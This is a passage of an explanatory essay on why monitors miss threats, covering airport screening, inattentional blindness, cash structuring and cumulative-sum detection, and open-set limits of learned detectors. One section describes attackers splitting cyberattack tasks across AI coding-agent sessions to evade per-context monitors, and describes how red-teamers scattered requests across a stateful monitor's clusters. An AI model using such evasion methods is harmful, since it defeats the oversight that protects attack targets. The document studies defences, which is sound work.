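In two of these cases, officials noticed the attacker, but their response did not address the danger. Staff in Paris found Reid suspicious and French police questioned him for so long that he missed his flight, but they let him fly the next day. The Los Angeles Times reported in January 2010 that US border officials had learned of Abdulmutallab's alleged extremist links while he was in the air and planned to question him when he landed in Detroit. That plan would have been reasonable for someone who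 might do harm in the United States, but his target was the plane.

Most of the new rules dealt with the object or hiding place the last attacker had used. Such rules have some value, because attackers copy methods that work, and a plotter who has to abandon a tested method may make mistakes with a new one. But the next plotters used something else each time, and the old rules tended to stay. American passengers were still taking off their shoes in 2025, more than 23 years after Reid's attempt.

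The liquid restrictions are a different case, because the authorities had known about the method for eleven years before imposing them. In January 1995, police in Manila uncovered the Bojinka plot, a plan to destroy about a dozen US airliners with liquid explosives. The plotters had already killed a passenger on a Philippine airliner in a trial run. Yet travellers could carry bottles of liquid onto planes until August 2006, probably because screeners had no quick way to test every bottle and a ban would inconvenience almost everyone. One of the Bojinka plotters, Abdul Hakim Murad, also told the Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. The commission on aviation security that Vice President Al Gore chaired in 1996 and 1997 concentrated on bombs and did not mention suicide hijackings.

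Much of the money after 2001 still went to stopping bombs. The Congressional Research Service (2004) describes a new fund to help airports build explosive-detection machines into their baggage systems, as well as laws that allowed pilots to carry guns. Unlike a list of banned objects, guns and reinforced doors make it harder to seize the controls whatever weapon a hijacker has brought. In 2013 the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had taken over airport screening, proposed allowing small knives again, partly because of the stronger doors. He wanted screeners to spend their time looking for bombs. Flight attendants, whom the doors don't protect, objected strongly, and he withdrew the proposal.

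The doors also rest on the assumption that the dangerous person is outside the cockpit. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. European regulators then recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, but relaxed the advice the following year. Even before then, the most plausible explanation for the 1999 crash of EgyptAir flight 990 was that one of its pilots had deliberately flown it into the sea.

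### Missing what screeners were trained to find

In June 2015 ABC News reported on covert tests of US checkpoints by the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General. Undercover testers carried mock explosives or banned weapons, and screeners failed to stop them in 67 of 70 attempts. In one test, a man set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down did not find the fake bomb taped to his back. The department reassigned the TSA's acting head and ordered more training.

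These results look worse than anything the Commission found at the checkpoints in 2001, but the problem is different. Screeners knew about bombs and guns, had equipment and procedures for finding them, and would have confiscated any they found, so more training and better machines can help. Neither would have helped in 2001 with knives that the rules told screeners to return.

The figure of 67 out of 70 probably overstates how often an ordinary smuggler would succeed, because the testers were insiders who could have known where the procedures were weak. The tests also covered only items already on the prohibited list, so even if screeners had caught every item, the results would not have shown whether they could catch unlisted ones.

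### Seeing only what the task requires

Experiments on attention give some reason to doubt that a human observer will notice something odd if it is not on any list of things to look for. People concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a fully visible but unexpected object. Psychologists call this failure "inattentional blindness."

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999. They showed people a 75-second video of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs, and asked them to count one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players, staying in view for five seconds. Of the 192 people whose results they analysed, 46% did not notice. Viewers missed the gorilla more often than the woman, and they missed more when the counting task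 was harder.

Of the people counting the black team's passes, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. This suggests that observers are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are looking for. That could help screeners notice a new threat that looks like an old one, but an attacker who is free to choose can pick one that doesn't.

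The experiment was partly a replication. In the 1970s, Ulric Neisser and his colleagues had used a similar game with superimposed films, and only 6 of 28 viewers reported a woman with an umbrella. Later studies used more realistic settings. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them, including a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard.

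In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. In the last set they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye-tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. The researchers also tested 25 people without medical training, who all missed the gorilla and were much worse at finding nodules.

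In another study in the review, radiologists missed medical findings that could be more harmful to ignore than a gorilla. They looked for lung nodules in a series of chest scans, the last of which also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the 50 radiologists, 33 did not report the mass and 15 did not report the lymph nodes.

Tools that help people with the main task can make this worse. In one small experiment, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver, some with the outlines of important structures drawn over the picture. The outlines made them more accurate, but only 1 of the 15 people who had them noticed either a stray screw or a misplaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who didn't. Software that highlights likely threats in a baggage image might have the same drawback, though this experiment can't show whether it does.

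### How far these findings go

Simons co-wrote the 2024 review, which is stricter about the evidence than popular accounts of the gorilla. An object is only unexpected once, because anyone who has noticed one gorilla may start looking for more. Many of the medical studies used several unexpected objects or did not explain how they decided who had noticed, so Hults and colleagues think most of them do not clearly show that inattentional blindness caused the errors. The samples were also usually small.

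Results conflict on whether expertise helps people notice the unexpected. Skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to see the gorilla in the video, and experienced police officers were more likely than trainees to see the gun. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a 2023 study, found that professional fingerprint examiners were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a print. One explanation is that experts are better at ignoring whatever does not matter to the task, which makes them efficient and is a weakness only if something they ignore turns out to matter.

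People who miss the object may not be blind to it. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) reports newer experiments that found signs of awareness in people who said they had seen nothing. This matters for theories of perception but helps a security checkpoint less, because a screener who doesn't report a faint impression will still let the bag through.

### Expecting a thing seldom

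Unlike the gorillas in Drew's experiment, cancer is something radiologists look for when they read screening mammograms, but they find it in only three or four of every 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Bombs in luggage are far rarer. The National Academies' *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) put the number of bags on US airlines at about a billion a year and assumed that a bomb would destroy a plane about once a decade, which works out to about one such bomb in ten billion bags.

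In 2005, Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner studied how the rarity of targets affects people searching for them. Volunteers, who knew throughout what kind of target they were looking for, searched artificial images made to resemble X-rayed luggage. They missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. As targets became rarer, the volunteers got used to answering "no" and spent less time searching.

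Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff soon questioned whether people were really failing to see the targets. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), they let volunteers correct their previous answer, and the volunteers caught many of their mistakes. This suggested that they had pressed the wrong key out of habit. The objection holds for simple displays, but in later experiments with more complicated, luggage-like images, people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

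Professionals also show the effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, in which half of the cases had cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 paper, cites other studies that found the effect in TSA officers and in drivers watching for hazards.

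People who are good at finding common threats can still be poor at finding rare ones in the same search. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from a mobile-phone game in which players look for illegal items in X-rayed bags. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Thirty of the game's 78 illegal items were in the rarest group. The players were not trained screeners, but the result shows that people may often miss a rare item even when it is on the list of things to look for.

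Rarity also affects which examples of a known threat people recognise. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* summarises evidence that people searching for rare targets mainly find the obvious or typical ones. A screener who knows that knives are prohibited may still miss one that doesn't look much like a knife, which helps an attacker nearly as much as a gap in the rules would.

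### Different remedies

Hults and colleagues argue that missing rare things and missing unexpected things may involve different mental processes, and so need different remedies. More conscientious airport baggage screeners miss fewer targets, so an employer could hire for that trait. But an analysis of 74 samples found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. Hults and colleagues suggest a second review by somebody with a different task or different expectations, who might not find the object surprising.

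Misses of rare targets have also been hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having people search in pairs and making them slow down. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public. If they are right, shorter shifts or more varied work may help.

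Many airports insert pictures of fictional threats into the X-ray images that screeners see, both to keep them alert and to measure their performance. This makes targets seem less rare, but the pictures come from a library of known threats, so screeners only practise finding what is in the library. Random inspection does not depend on a bag looking suspicious, but the person who opens the bag must still recognise what is inside and have the authority to keep it off the plane.

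## Harm that shows only across many inputs

Some harm gets past any monitor that judges inputs one at a time, because each input is acceptable by the monitor's own standard and the harm lies in the total. In these cases the monitor examines units smaller than the thing its designers want to find. A baggage screener who checks each bag separately has the same limitation, even if they recognise everything in every bag.

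Cash reporting is the classic example. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. People with a large sum to hide can split it into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring, which Congress made a crime in 1986. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the council that coordinates US bank examiners, explains that anyone who arranges cash transactions in order to avoid the reports is structuring, whatever the amounts and however many banks or days they use.

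### Twelve deposits of $9,000

Suppose a customer splits $108,000 in cash into twelve deposits of $9,000. A check on single deposits would pass all twelve, however accurate it was, because each is below $10,000.

The US federal regulation *Aggregation* therefore requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count as one bank, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day.

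This rule checks a customer's total for one day at one bank, instead of each transaction separately. It therefore covers a customer who makes two of the deposits on the same day, even at different branches, but not one who makes a single deposit each business day or visits twelve banks in one day. An early bulletin from OTS, which then regulated savings banks, told those banks that they needed no separate system to track totals over more than one business day.

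The duty also depends on what the bank knows. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, considered a case in which a customer wired money through two agents of the same company on one day. Only the company knew about both transactions, so neither agent could have worked out the total.

To catch patterns that last longer than a day, banks rely on suspicion. A Treasury ruling reprinted in the FDIC's *Administrative Rulings* (1988) describes a teller who noticed the same person buying between $9,000 and $9,900 of cashier's checks with cash every day. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank must file a report if it has reason to suspect that transactions totalling at least $5,000 are designed to evade the rules, but amounts close to $10,000 do not by themselves require a report.

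### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum detector can do some of what the teller did. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for factory inspection, where a machine may drift slightly out of adjustment without producing any single measurement that looks wrong. If x_t is the cash that a customer pays in on day t, the detector keeps a running score S_t, which starts at zero:

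S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Each day, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) monitor adds the new amount to the previous score, subtracts a fixed allowance, k, and resets any negative result to zero. It raises an alarm when the score goes above a limit, h. As Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, the subtraction pulls the score down in normal times, and the reset prevents a long quiet period from cancelling out new evidence.

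The table shows deposits by a shop that usually deposits about $3,000 a day but, from day 4, deposits $9,000 on most days. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and h is 10.

| Day | Cash paid in | Score with k = 4 | Score with k = 6 | Score with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
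| 7 | 9 | 14 (alarm) | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 9 | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 24 | 12 (alarm) | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 29 | 15 | 4 |

No day's cash exceeds $10,000, but the detector raises an alarm on day 9 if k is 6, which is halfway between the shop's usual takings and the suspicious amount. Lowering k to 4 moves the alarm up to day 7, but an honest shop with three $9,000 days in a row, perhaps over a holiday, would also trigger it. With k at 8, the alarm would not come until day 17 if the deposits continued.

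Changing h involves a similar tradeoff. If k stays at 6 and h drops from 10 to 5, the alarm comes on day 5, but two busy days in a row are enough to flag an honest shop. Small increases in h can greatly reduce false alarms. In the standard version, which measures everything in standard deviations and sets k at 0.5, raising h from 4 to 5 lengthens the average gap between false alarms from about 335 observations to 931. The average delay in noticing a rise of one standard deviation grows only from 8.4 observations to 10.4.

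Combining observations can reveal a shift much sooner than judging each one alone. In *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation after 10.4 observations on average, compared with 43.9 for a chart that uses only the latest value. The cumulative sum also gives fewer false alarms. The simpler chart detects sudden large shifts slightly faster, so engineers often run both.

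These figures assume that each observation is independent of the last. That is doubtful for shop takings, because busy days in December tend to follow one another. In an example from Bourazas, moderate correlation between successive values cuts the average gap between false alarms from 200 observations to 38.

Unlike a worn machine, a bank customer may know about the detector. A customer who never deposits more than k in a day keeps the score at zero indefinitely. With k at 6, that could be $6,000 every business day, or about $1.5 million a year. But the detector does limit how much anyone can deposit without raising an alarm. Over any n days, the total cannot exceed h + kn, whatever order the deposits come in. With k at 6 and h at 10, the limit for twelve days is $82,000, so twelve daily deposits of $9,000 would always raise an alarm. An average detection rate can't provide this worst-case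 guarantee, but the guarantee covers only deposits that the bank has linked to the same customer.

### Linking requests from different accounts

Bank examiners usually make that link by identifying the customer. FFIEC's *Appendix O* suggests that they ask for a list of cash transactions of $7,000 or more, showing each customer's bank or Social Security number. They can sometimes connect transactions without knowing who made them. FFIEC notes that money orders bought to avoid the reports often have consecutive serial numbers, the same handwriting or the same small stamp.

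Companies that provide AI agents face the same problem, and they often have weaker proof of a user's identity than a bank does. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent against about thirty targets. The attackers gave the agent small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

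In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) try to make such connections while an attack is under way. Standard monitors score one agent's context, the text the agent is working from. If an attacker spreads a task over many accounts, no single context has to contain the harmful aim. The researchers built an attack of this kind to test monitors. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack split up within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate contexts.

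Their defence starts with the standard monitor, which gives each request a suspicion score. A second program converts the agent's context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system groups earlier requests from all users into clusters and compares the new embedding with each cluster's average. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Comparing a request with a limited number of clusters takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier transcript.

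The system stores each cluster's most suspicious contexts, without duplicates. A language model reviews them together when a new request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse, or when several moderate scores in the cluster add up to more than a set limit. The scores add up much as small excesses do in the cumulative sum. The language model then allows or refuses the new request. Because it reviews so few requests, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

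### How well it worked

Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among harmless transcripts from coding agents and web tasks, with 10 or 100 of these for every harmful transcript. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

With 10 times as much harmless traffic, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while wrongly refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. So standard monitors detect these attacks better than Brown and colleagues suggest, presumably because at least one piece often looks suspicious by itself.

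With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both with 1.5% of harmless conversations refused. Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. These figures show a fall in detection for both monitors more clearly than they show a narrowing advantage, although the false positive rates also differ between the two traffic levels. A large provider would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

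The main result is that the new monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier. At a looser setting with the heavier traffic, its delay score was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor. The score counts missed attacks at their full length, and the new monitor missed fewer (15% against 32%), so part of the improvement may come from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

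Six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its workings. They found that rewording could scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters, and that old, ambiguous evidence could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues therefore let a request belong to several related clusters and kept only the strongest evidence. They were surprised that the monitor also caught ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, because attackers tried variants of the same request from different accounts.

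*Magnet* (2026), a paper on misuse spread over many sessions, recommends instead tracking what a user has gradually become able to do with the system's help, separately from whether the user seems to intend harm. This avoids having to find a harmful purpose in pieces that look innocent. But harmless users accumulate abilities too, so someone would still have to decide which abilities justify stepping in. *Magnet* also warns that condensing a history along a single dimension can lose the relevant signal among irrelevant content. The cumulative sum has a similar weakness, since the single quiet day in the table lowered the score by three points with k at 6.

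### Innocent people who fit the pattern

To link inputs, a monitor's owner has to know more about every user. A bank that wants to add up cash across accounts has to find out who controls each one. An AI provider can avoid some of these identity checks by grouping requests by content, but it then has to keep text from many users' conversations. A language model may also read extracts from several customers' work to judge one of them, and most of those customers will have done nothing wrong.

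Some innocent customers will look guilty. If a bank customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday, FFIEC tells staff to look at the account's history before assuming that this is structuring. Federal tax investigators were less careful. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report from the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, examined structuring investigations that led to seizures of money. In 91% of the 278 cases where the source of the money was clear, it was legal. The owners included restaurants, jewellers and petrol stations.

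Structuring deposits is a crime even when the money is legal, so not all of these owners were innocent. But the seizure programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and the agents had generally relied on the pattern of deposits without first asking the owners about it. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations, and in most of those cases TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had looked into the explanations. The investigators had mostly stopped pursuing legal money in October 2014, and later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back.

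In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department might raise the reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). These changes could spare many ordinary businesses from being reported, but they might also make old accounts more valuable to criminals, just as the bench thieves in Central Park benefited once the police knew them.

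A monitor that groups AI users could make mistakes like the tax investigators'. Brown and colleagues tell their reviewing model to treat similar offensive steps in different sessions as strong evidence of misuse, but students working on the same security exercise would produce the same pattern. In the instructions, they tell the model not to refuse merely because someone mentions such exercises, but also acknowledge that the policy can block legitimate defensive work. The harmless transcripts in the experiment came mostly from software and web tasks and probably included few security professionals, so the measured false positive rates may understate the rate for the harmless users most likely to resemble attackers. A cautious provider could have a person investigate suspicious clusters and refuse requests only on stronger evidence, though it would then respond more slowly.

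### The edge of a wider unit

Widening the unit of analysis still leaves a monitor unable to see harm spread across several units. A daily total misses deposits made on different days, and a total for one bank misses deposits at another. Grouping requests by meaning can separate two that serve the same plan, because they may have little else in common. Clusters are also limited in time. A monitor that keeps weak evidence forever will accuse more innocent people, as the false alarms from old evidence showed, but discarding that evidence gives an attacker a reason to wait.

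A monitor that groups every account at one AI provider still covers only that provider. If companies pooled their records, they could catch attackers who use several services, but this would further reduce everyone's privacy, and they would still have no record of what people do with models on their own computers. In the main attack that Brown and colleagues built, a model that anyone can download held the whole plan, and the monitor received only the pieces of work that this model handed to other agents.

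## Learned detectors and kinds of attack missing from their training

People wrote the $10,000 reporting rule, and anyone can read it to find out what it covers. A learned detector is harder to inspect. Its designers collect examples of harmless and harmful inputs, label them, and run an algorithm that finds a rule for telling the two groups apart. This rule gives an answer for every possible input, including kinds that were missing from the examples.

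Designers who rely on all of these answers are making the closed-world assumption that the training data includes every kind of input the detector will see. *A Survey of Stealth Malware Attacks* (Rudd, Rozsa and colleagues, 2016) lists six flawed assumptions that make machine learning hard to apply to malware and network intrusions, and describes this one as the most important.

### Labels for regions without data

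A classifier sorts inputs into classes. It describes each input by a list of numbers, called features, which act as coordinates, and training draws a boundary between the labelled groups. Suppose a detector uses only one feature, the megabytes a computer sends during a session. In the training data, the attacks are brief scans that send 0 to 10 MB, and the harmless sessions send 30 to 50 MB. A common method would put the boundary in the middle of the gap, at 20 MB, and label sessions below it attacks and those above it harmless.

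If an intruder copies a whole database and sends 900 MB, the detector labels the session harmless because 900 is above 20, even though no training session was close to that size. Many detectors also use distance from the boundary as a measure of confidence. If this one did, it would give the theft a higher confidence score than any of the harmless sessions in its training data.

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the same problem with pictures of animals. A classifier that has learned to separate dogs from birds and frogs will probably label a raccoon "dog", because the region it labels "dog" has no boundary on the side away from the birds and frogs.

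*Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (Cruz, Coleman and colleagues, 2017) explains why a detector with only two labels, harmless and malicious, still has this problem. Although every input is one or the other, an input can still be far from every training example. In practice, "malicious" means "on the same side of the boundary as the collected attacks", and merging all attacks under that label makes the gaps between them harder to notice.

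Cruz and colleagues tested two classifiers on a set of network records from 1999 whose test portion contains attacks absent from the training portion. One was a standard classifier whose estimated probabilities can stay near 100% however far an input is from the training data. The other's probabilities fall to zero as that distance grows. When both could answer "unknown", they both scored 91.5%, but more than 95% of the test data belonged to known types, so overall accuracy could hardly show a difference between them. Once unknown types counted for about 7% of the score, the second classifier scored higher. The records were already badly out of date in 2017, and Cruz and colleagues present the result as a check on the theory.

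### Finding things that resemble nothing known

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised the closed-world problem for network security in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Researchers had published many learned systems for detecting unusual traffic, but few organisations used them. Most organisations relied on signatures, descriptions of particular known attacks. Sommer and Paxson asked why machine learning had done so well at recommending products and filtering spam but not at detecting network attacks.

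Their main answer was that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble earlier examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter has plenty of examples of both spam and ordinary mail. A system meant to find new attacks has no examples of them, so its designers often train it on normal traffic alone and have it flag everything else as suspicious. This works only if the training data cover nearly everything that normal users do. The closed-world assumption now applies to the harmless inputs instead of the attacks, and when it fails, the system raises a false alarm.

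Sommer and Paxson thought that false alarms did more damage in network security than in most other uses of machine learning. A bad book recommendation does a shop very little harm, but an analyst has to investigate each alert, and most networks produce odd traffic all the time for innocent reasons. The analyst also can't tell whether traffic is harmful just from an alert that it is unusual. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow, well-understood kind of attack and build a detector for that, rather than abandon machine learning. This is good advice for catching the chosen attack, but following it means giving up much of the original hope of catching attacks that nobody had listed.

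### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much a classifier claims beyond its evidence. They call the space far from any known example of a class "open space". The open space risk is the share of the territory carrying a class label that is open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 if the classifier gives input x the label and 0 if it doesn't. O is the open space that receives the label, and S is a large ball that contains both O and all the training examples of the class. The integrals measure size.

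If no session can send more than 1,000 MB, the megabyte detector's harmless label covers everything from 20 to 1,000 MB, a width of 980 MB. If anything within 10 MB of the range of known harmless sessions counts as close to them, only 20 to 60 MB is close, which leaves 940 MB of open space. The open space risk is 940/980, or about 96%.

With an upper limit of 70 MB, the stolen database no longer counts as harmless. The labelled stretch shrinks to 50 MB, of which 10 MB is open, so the risk falls to 20%. An upper limit of 60 MB would bring the risk to zero, but an honest user who sent 65 MB would then trigger an alert. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise a combined total, R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets how much that error matters. Their method adds a second boundary on the far side of the known examples, much like the upper limit here.

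The exact figure matters little because it depends on the assumed maximum session size. If sessions could send up to 10,000 MB, the original detector's risk would rise from 96% to 99.6% without any change in its behaviour on real traffic. Scheirer and colleagues offer the formula as only one possible definition. The formula also measures the size of a region, not how likely an attack is to fall there. An outer limit will not catch an intruder who sends 40 MB, because that amount is in the middle of the harmless range.

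### What a random split hides

Designers usually test a learned detector by shuffling the labelled examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. If the data include 500 packets (small units of network traffic) from one kind of attack, and the designers keep 20% of the data for testing, about 400 of those packets will go into training and 100 into the test. The test then measures how well the detector recognises more packets from a kind of attack it was trained on.

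A random split will almost never show how the detector handles a kind of attack missing from its training, even if that kind is rare. If a kind has only five packets and 20% of all packets go to the test set, the chance that all five land there is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

*A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters for detectors that protect industrial equipment. Detection should be easier there because the network traffic is repetitive and predictable. Research papers had reported detection rates above 99%, and often claimed that their detectors would catch new attacks. Kus and colleagues tested three published detectors on traffic from a small gas pipeline system used for security research, which has a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the 274,628 packets belonged to attacks, which were of 35 types in seven categories.

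Researchers removed one category of attack from the training data, retrained each detector, and tested it on the removed attacks. They then restored that category and repeated the process with the next. They also did this for each of the 35 attack types. The three detectors were a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between classes; and a BLSTM, a neural network that reads sequences.

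Kus and colleagues give a headline detection rate of 3.2% to 14.7% for some attacks left out of training, and they report one lower result in their text. The table gives some of the results for whole categories of attack.

| Category left out of training | Detector | Share of its packets detected |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious changes to settings | Random forest | 2.2% |
| Malicious commands to devices | BLSTM | 6.3% |
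| Scanning the system for information | Support vector machine | 28.4% |
| More elaborate false sensor readings | Support vector machine | 39.6% |
| More elaborate false sensor readings | Random forest | 55.8% |
| Malicious function codes | Support vector machine | 54.1% |
| Malicious function codes | Random forest | 100% |

With every category in the training data, the random forest detected 97.8% of the malicious changes to settings, and the BLSTM detected 90.3% of the malicious commands. Leaving out a category hardly changed precision, the share of alerts that are correct, or, for the most part, detection of the other categories. Someone who looked only at these figures would have no reason to suspect a problem.

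### Why some unfamiliar attacks were still easy

The detectors did catch some attacks they had not trained on, and Kus and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why. They trained each detector on harmless traffic and a single category of attack. Detectors trained on malicious function codes, which tell a device what kind of operation to perform, often caught scanning too, and vice versa. Both categories used codes that never appear in the pipeline's normal traffic.

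Training on either category of false sensor readings also helped detect the other. A random forest trained only on the simpler kind caught 55.0% of the more elaborate kind. Training on all six categories other than the elaborate kind raised this only to 55.8%.

Attacks that people would put in the same category can look very different to a detector. Three attacks in the dataset are described as "random value attacks" on the pressure reading. Two send absurd values, such as 0 or a number with 32 digits, and the detectors caught them without being trained on them. The third, like the intruder who sends 40 MB, mostly stays within the normal range, with pressure values such as 7.52, and detection dropped sharply when it was missing from training. A detector's success on one unfamiliar attack is therefore weak evidence that it will catch the next.

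Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors had mostly learned signatures of the attacks in their training data. This seems right for these three, but the study covers only one small pipeline. They tried to include more detectors but couldn't reproduce the published results. Detectors trained only on harmless traffic wouldn't learn attack signatures, but the earlier research they cite found that such detectors generally miss more attacks and raise more false alarms, as Sommer and Paxson would have expected.

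### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Instead of forcing every input into a known class, a detector can also produce a score for how unfamiliar the input is, and send unfamiliar ones to a person. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. Two common scores use numbers that a neural network already computes. Before choosing a label, the network gives each class c a raw score, f_c, which can be any number. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

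p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The maximum class probability is the largest of these. If it is low, the detector treats the input as unfamiliar. The energy score skips the division and uses the total size of the raw scores:

E = −log Σ_c exp(f_c)

An input that produces large raw scores has low energy, and the detector classifies it as familiar. Higher energy suggests that an input resembles none of the known classes.

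The following made-up example has two classes, harmless and attack.

| Input | Raw score for harmless | Raw score for attack | Maximum probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary session | 9 | 3 | 99.8% | −9.0 |
| Borderline session of a familiar kind | 9 | 8.8 | 55.0% | −9.6 |
| New attack, weak match to either class | 2 | −4 | 99.8% | −2.0 |
| New attack, far out on the harmless side | 15 | 1 | Over 99.9% | −15.0 |

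A rule that flags inputs whose maximum probability is below 90% catches only the borderline session, which isn't new. It misses the first new attack because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so a gap of 6 gives the same probability whether the scores are high or low. A rule that flags energy above −5 catches that attack and does not flag the borderline session.

Neither rule catches the last attack, which resembles the 900 MB session. The network's raw score for "harmless" keeps growing with distance from the boundary, so both measures rate the input as more familiar than an ordinary session. Boult, in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), sums up the general difficulty as "uncertain is not unknown." An input can be hard to classify without being new, and a system can classify a new input with high confidence.

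Designers also have to choose the detector's cut-offs. They can set one so that, say, 5% of familiar harmless inputs trigger an alert, because they have examples of those inputs. They can't set the share of new attacks the detector will catch in the same way, because they don't have examples of those attacks.

### What no training method can guarantee

Better scores may help, but there is a limit to what any score can guarantee. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang (2022) proved that, without further assumptions, no single training method works for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A method works in this sense if the detector it produces gets arbitrarily close to the best one available as the method receives more familiar examples, at a rate that holds in every case.

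For example, suppose that harmless sessions send 30 to 50 MB, and that new attacks send 900 MB in one case and 40 MB in another. The training data contain only familiar sessions, so they are the same in both cases, and any given training method will produce the same detector. In the first case, the best detector accepts everything from 30 to 50 MB. In the second, if attacks are common enough, the best detector rejects sessions near 40 MB, even though this causes some false alarms. No single detector can be the best in both cases, and more familiar data won't show which case applies.

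The difficulty can remain even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang proved that detection in that setting is learnable with a standard type of neural network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If the number is finite, enough data will include practically every familiar input, and the detector can reject the rest. If it is infinite, there are always gaps between the examples, and the data don't determine whether an input in a gap is familiar. An AI agent's transcript has a finite number of possible versions if its length is limited, but far too many for this to help.

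These results are about guarantees, so they don't mean that every detector will fail. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), a longer treatment, notes that some conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case.

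The main difficulty for security is that an attacker influences which case the detector faces. A wildlife-sorting camera may reasonably rely on new animals looking different from the ones it was trained on. But if a security detector relies on new attacks being far from normal traffic, an attacker who learns this has a reason to make attacks resemble normal traffic.

### Detectors for AI agents' tool calls

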